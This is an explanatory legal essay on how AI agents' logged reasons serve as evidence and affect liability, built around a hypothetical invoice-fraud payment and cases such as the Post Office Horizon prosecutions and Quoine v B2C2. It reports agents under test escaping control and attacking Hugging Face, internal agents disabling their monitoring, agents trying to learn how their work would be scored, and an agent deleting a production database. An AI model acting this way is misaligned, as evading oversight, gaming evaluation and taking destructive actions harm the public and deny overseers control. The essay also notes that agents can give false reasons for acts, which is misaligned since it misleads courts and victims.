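Harrow & Pike would do better to present the record alongside the bank's records, the email and the accounting system's entry for Okafor's approval. If an expert's reruns also support the stated reason, the jury has grounds to believe it without relying on the agent's honesty.

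### England's presumption and the Post Office cases

English law has taken a more trusting approach to computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, arguing that most computer errors were either easy to notice or came from the data entered. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

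Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption saves time when nobody has a serious reason to doubt a record. But it requires the person disputing the record to produce that evidence first, and that person may have no access to the machine.

The Post Office cases show how much harm this can do. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon reported money missing from a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these cases.

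Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was convicted in 2010 of stealing about 74,000 pounds and sent to prison. She argued that Horizon might be at fault, but she couldn't identify the error in a system that other people controlled. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

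The presumption was only part of the cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose problems it knew about, and some courts accepted its data without asking for much supporting evidence. Still, a rule requiring prosecutors to establish Horizon's reliability would have given defendants a reason to demand this information earlier.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing how criminal courts treat evidence generated by software. Ministers had to decide which software a new rule should cover, since requiring proof for every text message or breath test would slow ordinary trials. The wider response to the Post Office Horizon scandal was still unfinished in 2026. In July, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions of subpostmasters brought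 by the government's benefits department. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), which tracks the public inquiry's recommendations, was updated in October.

Such a presumption would suit an agent's declarations even less than it suited Horizon. Okafor might be in much the same position as Misra if her employer blamed her for the lost 48,200 dollars, because the company and its supplier would control the recorder, the agent and the logs. She would also face a problem that Misra didn't, because an agent can give a false reason when every component is working as designed, whereas Horizon's false shortfalls came from faults that an expert could in principle find. Evidence that the computer was in order would therefore be of very little help to a court deciding whether to believe the agent's reason.

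## How a record changes who is liable

Suppose a jury believes everything in record AP-20931, including that the agent paid because it mistook the forged email for a genuine one. Someone other than the agent must still bear the $48,200 loss, because the agent owns nothing and can't be sued. The agent's stated reason can affect the outcome if the claim depends on what a person knew or wanted, but many claims don't.

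### Whose state of mind matters

American criminal law usually distinguishes four states of mind. The definitions below follow the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have drawn on. The examples are hypotheticals in which Okafor saw the new account number before the payment went out.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants the result | She is working with the fraudster |
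| Knowledge | She is practically certain of the result | She is sure the account isn't Lindqvist's and lets the payment go anyway |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and ignores it | She suspects fraud but doesn't phone |
| Negligence | She isn't aware of the risk but should be | Fraud never crosses her mind, though a reasonable manager would have thought of it |

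In a civil claim for negligence, the claimant has to show that someone who owed a duty of care fell short of it and caused harm, but doesn't have to prove any particular state of mind.

The fraudster acted with purpose but has presumably vanished, so Lindqvist will want its money from Harrow & Pike, because paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another and wired about $736,000 to a hacker, who had sent new bank details from the seller's email account. The Sixth Circuit ordered a trial on whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care. On that approach, the agent's reason for thinking it didn't need to telephone Lindqvist matters very little compared with the fact that nobody did.

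A claim against the fraudster's bank is harder because it depends on the bank's actual knowledge. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a company that had received a similar email sent about $559,000 to an account at a credit union. The credit union's software produced warnings that the name on the payments didn't match the account, but nobody read them. The Fourth Circuit held that the credit union wasn't liable. Under that rule, a company can have a fact in its log without legally knowing it.

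### Agents without intentions

If a claim requires intention and an AI agent has none, a company might escape liability by giving an employee's job to an agent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a claim against a human actor would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

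Both methods are familiar. Courts already interpret contracts by what a reasonable person would take the words to mean, regardless of what the parties privately intended. Ayres and Balkin would also stop a company from lowering its duty of care by using an agent instead of a person. If an agent makes a contract for a company, the company can't object that it didn't know what the agent was doing.

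Under this approach, nobody would have to prove why Harrow & Pike's agent paid. The court would ask whether a careful company would let an agent accept new bank details without a phone call, and whether a careful developer would have tested the agent on forged invoices. The declarations could still help answer both questions. If fifty earlier entries listed "supplier sent new bank details" as a reason and no phone call followed any of them, the company's procedure was at fault long before October.

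The proposal depends on Ayres and Balkin's argument that subjective standards mainly protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how others would take his words, partly so that fear of prosecution wouldn't silence lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and can't fear prosecution.

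A newspaper that prints a falsehood about a politician is liable only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A company whose agent wrote the same statement would be liable for carelessness alone, so it might restrict the agent far more than an editor restricts a reporter. Ayres and Balkin would probably accept that restriction, since they want companies to pay for the risks they create.

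They wrote in 2024 that AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have", don't have intentions as humans do. That premise may also become outdated, since agents now pursue goals over much longer tasks. But a company can be careless in supervising an agent whether or not the agent has intentions, much as an employer can be careless in supervising a clerk.

### Defining intent for an algorithm

The intent requirement is hard to drop from some claims, such as fraud or deliberately breaking into someone's computer system. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) offers definitions of intent that courts could apply without adopting a theory of how any particular AI works.

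*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) summarises Ashton's requirements for intent. An agent intends a result only if it foresees that its action could cause that result, though the result needn't be likely. The test uses the agent's beliefs, even if they are wrong, and an agent can intend something it fails to achieve. By these standards, Harrow & Pike's agent intended to pay Lindqvist, although it failed, and did not intend to enrich a fraudster.

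The 2024 paper adds a formal definition that researchers can apply to behavior. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about a result if another action would have suited it just as well had the result been guaranteed. An investigator could test this by telling some copies of the payment agent that invoice LT-3382 has already been settled. If the copies stop paying, settling the invoice was probably the agent's goal. If they keep paying, the agent had some other reason to pay, regardless of the goal it declared.

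This definition covers only results that the agent wants, whether as ends or as means. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, warns that such a narrow definition lets unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side effects. Criminal law addresses this problem through oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person foresees as practically certain. If the PocketOS agent had known that the volume held live bookings and had deleted it anyway to clear the credential mismatch, it would have obliquely intended to destroy the bookings, even without wanting to.

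A declaration made before the act would be useful evidence of what the agent foresaw. "Staging only" would count against oblique intent and "production database" would count in favour of it, though agents may not report their own states accurately.

Even a sound definition doesn't determine who is liable. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates an AI system's legal status from who is responsible for its conduct. It proposes factors for treating that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. A court could then attribute the agent's intent to the company, much as it can attribute an employee's.

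This differs from Ayres and Balkin's approach mainly in what a claimant has to prove. If the agent's intent counts, the claimant must prove it, so the declared reason becomes central evidence. Under a reasonable-care standard, the claimant can win without mentioning the declared reason, which is easier for most victims.

### When the programmer's knowledge counted

*Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020) is the leading case on whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange, using a program designed by Mr Boonen. He had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market price, if the exchange's order book ever became empty or abnormally thin.

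On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several of its systems, the order book thinned out. The platform automatically closed the positions of two traders who had borrowed to trade, and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it.

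No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority examined what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and had meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had not, and that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so it upheld the contracts. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that Lord Mance, who dissented, asked instead what would have been obvious to a reasonable person, which didn't depend on Boonen's foresight.

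Quoine also relied on an email Boonen had sent the morning after, with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The court held that the email could show only what he thought after he learned of the trades, which was too late to matter. If anything, his alarm suggested that he hadn't planned for such a mistake. A declaration recorded before a trade would fall within the relevant period, although in Quoine's case the program's own account would have helped only if it was evidence of what Boonen knew.

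The reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so the court could trace a trade back to the instruction that produced it and ask why Boonen had written that instruction. Harrow & Pike's agent trusted the Lindqvist email without anyone having written an instruction to do so.

Two parts of the judgment do carry over. The first is that the programmer needn't have foreseen the exact mistake, only the type of mistake. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets," the court said. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a similar argument about American negligence law, where developers may claim that a harm was unforeseeable because the agent caused it in a novel or obscure way. The company that sold the payment agent couldn't have predicted an email about Lindqvist, but it surely knew that fraudsters forge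 suppliers' emails.

The second is that knowledge gained while the program is running also counts, including what the person running it learns. Any declaration could provide such knowledge. If Harrow & Pike's financial controller had read three entries in September that showed payments to unconfirmed accounts, and had left the agent running, the company could hardly claim that October's loss was unexpected.

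The Singapore court treats wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge. A company that stops reading its agent's declarations because it fears what they contain would therefore be in a much weaker position than the credit union in *Studco*. The credit union escaped liability for warnings it never looked at, but under a different law and with no finding that it had avoided them on purpose.

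In contract disputes, the agent's reason may not matter. Under *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old, a buyer's mistake about what he is getting doesn't release him unless it concerns a term of the contract. If a purchasing agent declares "buying oats because they are old" and nobody promised old oats, the declaration is good evidence of a mistake, but the buyer is still bound by the contract.

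### How the invoice record cuts both ways

The same entry in the log can help or hurt Harrow & Pike, depending on what else happened:

| Entry | How it might help the company | How it might hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk "low" | Nobody had a warning | The company relied on a rating that it had never tested |
| Risk "high", payment held for a check | The company looked for danger and responded | If the check was careless, the company had been on notice |
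| Risk "high", payment sent | The agent at least raised the alarm | The company ignored a warning |
| "Supplier sent new bank details" | The agent disclosed the change | The company had the decisive fact and didn't act on it |
| "Approved by M. Okafor" | A person supervised the agent | The final decision was the company's, not the seller's |

The rating makes less difference to an ordinary negligence claim than it seems to. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent:

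```
careless if  B < P × L

B = cost of the precaution
P = chance of the loss without it
L = size of the loss
```

Suppose a call to Lindqvist costs ten dollars of staff time and would certainly expose the fraud. If "low" means a one in 1,000 risk of losing 48,200 dollars, the expected loss is 48.20 dollars, so skipping the call was careless even if the rating was right. The call is worthwhile unless the risk is below one in 4,820. A court would in any case use the risk that a reasonable company would have recognised, whatever rating the agent recorded.

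A recorded "high" matters more if the claimant wants punitive damages. Many American states allow these only for something worse than carelessness, such as consciously ignoring a serious danger. The claimant would have to show that a person at Harrow & Pike had seen the rating, or persuade the court to treat the agent's warning as the company's knowledge. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn while doing their jobs, but they have not settled how far this applies to software.

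Okafor's name, by contrast, can shift part of the blame to her and so to her employer. In a state with pure comparative fault, a jury that found Harrow & Pike 60% responsible would cut the award against the seller from $48,200 to $19,280. In many other states, a claimant that is more than half responsible gets nothing. Her actual approval came before the new account details, so it deserves little weight, but the seller has good reason to show the jury the line with her name. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

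The division of liability between Okafor and her employer matters less to outsiders, since employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work. The contract between Harrow & Pike and the seller may matter most if it caps damages or makes the customer responsible for reviewing payments.

### Duties to disclose and keep evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it riskier to withhold records. It applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

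Harrow & Pike couldn't use the directive, because only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It does cover the destruction of data that its owner doesn't use professionally, such as a retired teacher's family photographs deleted by an agent she asked to tidy her computer.

Under Article 9, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has shown enough to make her claim plausible. This could include the agent's declarations, if the company has them. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court may require the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

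Article 10 then gives her several rebuttable presumptions. The court must presume that the agent was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

The directive's preamble lists missing logging, where the law requires it, as an example of breaking such rules. That could eventually strengthen the AI Act's logging duties, though they cover only high-risk systems. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

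These rules don't require the company to create a declaration it never made. Having no records might still hurt the company, because the teacher could argue that their absence is one reason she can't prove what went wrong.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered cases more like the invoice. It would have applied to fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

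In American federal courts, parties can already demand relevant records from each other. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic evidence for litigation but lost it by not taking reasonable steps. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure that harm. Before telling jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it, not just that it was grossly careless.

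Harrow & Pike should therefore suspend any automatic deletion as soon as it expects a lawsuit, which would be about when it discovers the fraud. If it forgot and the log was deleted after six months, it would probably avoid the harshest penalty. It might avoid any penalty if the company that provides the agent's model still had a copy of the declaration. Rule 37(e) does not apply to evidence that can be restored or replaced, or to records that never existed.

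### How plaintiffs are using records now

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm by itself. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. The company that sold Harrow & Pike its agent could not argue that the agent decided on its own, but it could still argue that Okafor was at fault. Records of warnings and approvals become more valuable because defendants have to rely on these remaining arguments.

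The State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. At a press conference quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the people who build and run these systems are responsible for what the systems do, and that nobody can shift the blame to the machines.

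The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) focuses on OpenAI's state of mind rather than the agents'. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how their work would be scored. That finding would matter here chiefly as evidence of what OpenAI should have expected.

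OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, even though the transcripts that METR read afterwards contained the agents' reasoning. If a company stores its agents' reasoning but doesn't notice hundreds of them discussing an attack, those records are evidence of poor monitoring.

Much of the state's material comes from OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the state contrasts this with the 27 incidents the company had made public. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites two of the company's publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and in the other it found that more capable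 models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

The state also objects to how little OpenAI disclosed. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Perhaps for that reason, the state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't know them first-hand. No court has yet ruled on them.

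What OpenAI knew may be important to the claim that it created a public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court required proof that paint companies had actually known lead paint was dangerous when they promoted it. The evidence against Sherwin-Williams included a company publication from 1900 that described white lead as a deadly poison.

Private plaintiffs have less evidence. In the same month, four nonprofit groups sued five AI companies over escaped agents and other incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples taken from news reports, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups may get the companies' logs if the case goes ahead.

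Plaintiffs in chatbot cases also rely on internal warnings. Seven suits filed in California in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite such warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

### Will companies record less?

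A company lawyer who reads these complaints could reasonably conclude that candid records are dangerous. In 2014 American regulators published a General Motors training presentation that gave employees 69 words to avoid when writing about safety problems, including "defect" and "deathtrap". It suggested "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The regulators released it with a settlement in which the company paid $35 million for reporting faulty ignition switches late.

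Employees forget or ignore such advice, but an agent might follow it in every entry if its instructions included a line like "describe payments neutrally and don't speculate about fraud". Developers could get the same result without a written instruction by training the agent on declarations that their lawyers had approved. A written instruction would at least leave evidence, and a jury might find it more damaging than the entries it was meant to prevent.

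A company's temptation to discourage candid records depends on who bears the loss. Harrow & Pike loses its own money when its agent pays a fraudster, so a blunt warning from the agent could save it 48,200 dollars. When the victims are outsiders, such as the drivers left without rental cars after the PocketOS deletion, the company gains less from a warning and may fear the lawsuit more. Records are therefore likely to be least candid when outsiders most need them.

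One remedy is to make certain fields mandatory. This works well for facts that software can fill in or that can be checked against outside records, such as the account number on file or a call to the supplier, but badly for the agent's reasons, because an agent can fill any text box with something bland. A regulator that wants useful records should therefore require more facts and rely less on written explanations.

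Lawmakers could also protect candid records from some uses in court. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 has a similar purpose. If a company adds a safety measure after an accident, the victim can't use the change to prove the company was negligent.

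The comparison with pilots is imperfect because their reports to NASA supplement other evidence, such as radar and flight recorders, while an agent's declaration may be the only record of why it acted. If companies could keep declarations secret, victims would lose the evidence the records were meant to provide. If protection came with conditions, companies might also game the conditions, as happened with trading plans, or produce entries only to qualify for protection, which critics say has happened with consent forms.

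The third reply is to penalise companies that withhold their logs. Suppose five companies have logs that would justify damages of 0, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 dollars. If the court assumes the average, 50,000, for any company that withholds its log, the first two will produce theirs. The average for the remaining three is then 75,000, so the third company produces its log too. That raises the average to 87,500, so the fourth does the same. Only the company with the worst log still withholds it, and the court can infer that the log would justify damages of 100,000. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981.

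Courts can fairly infer the worst from a missing log only if they know that the log exists. A company that never kept a log also has nothing to produce, and it would be unfair to treat it like the worst offender if nobody had required it to keep one. Most companies that use agents have no such duty, and the AI Act's logging duty doesn't cover an agent's reasons. Harsh inferences also punish companies that lose logs by accident, such as during a storage migration. Rule 37(e) reserves the worst penalties for deliberate loss, partly because companies were keeping enormous amounts of data for fear of being penalized for losing it.

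Penalising silence therefore requires a duty to record, and the two would work best together if lawmakers treated facts and judgments differently. For a payment to a new account, they could require a record of the old number, the new number and any telephone call. If that record was missing without a good explanation, a court could presume that it would have counted against the company. The agent's risk rating could have limited protection. A claimant could use it to show that the company ignored a warning that an employee had read, but not to argue that the company should have known of the danger merely because its agent wrote "high". Harrow & Pike would then have less to lose by letting its agent flag risks, though the law would have to treat a blanket policy of not reading the ratings as wilful blindness, not as a defence.
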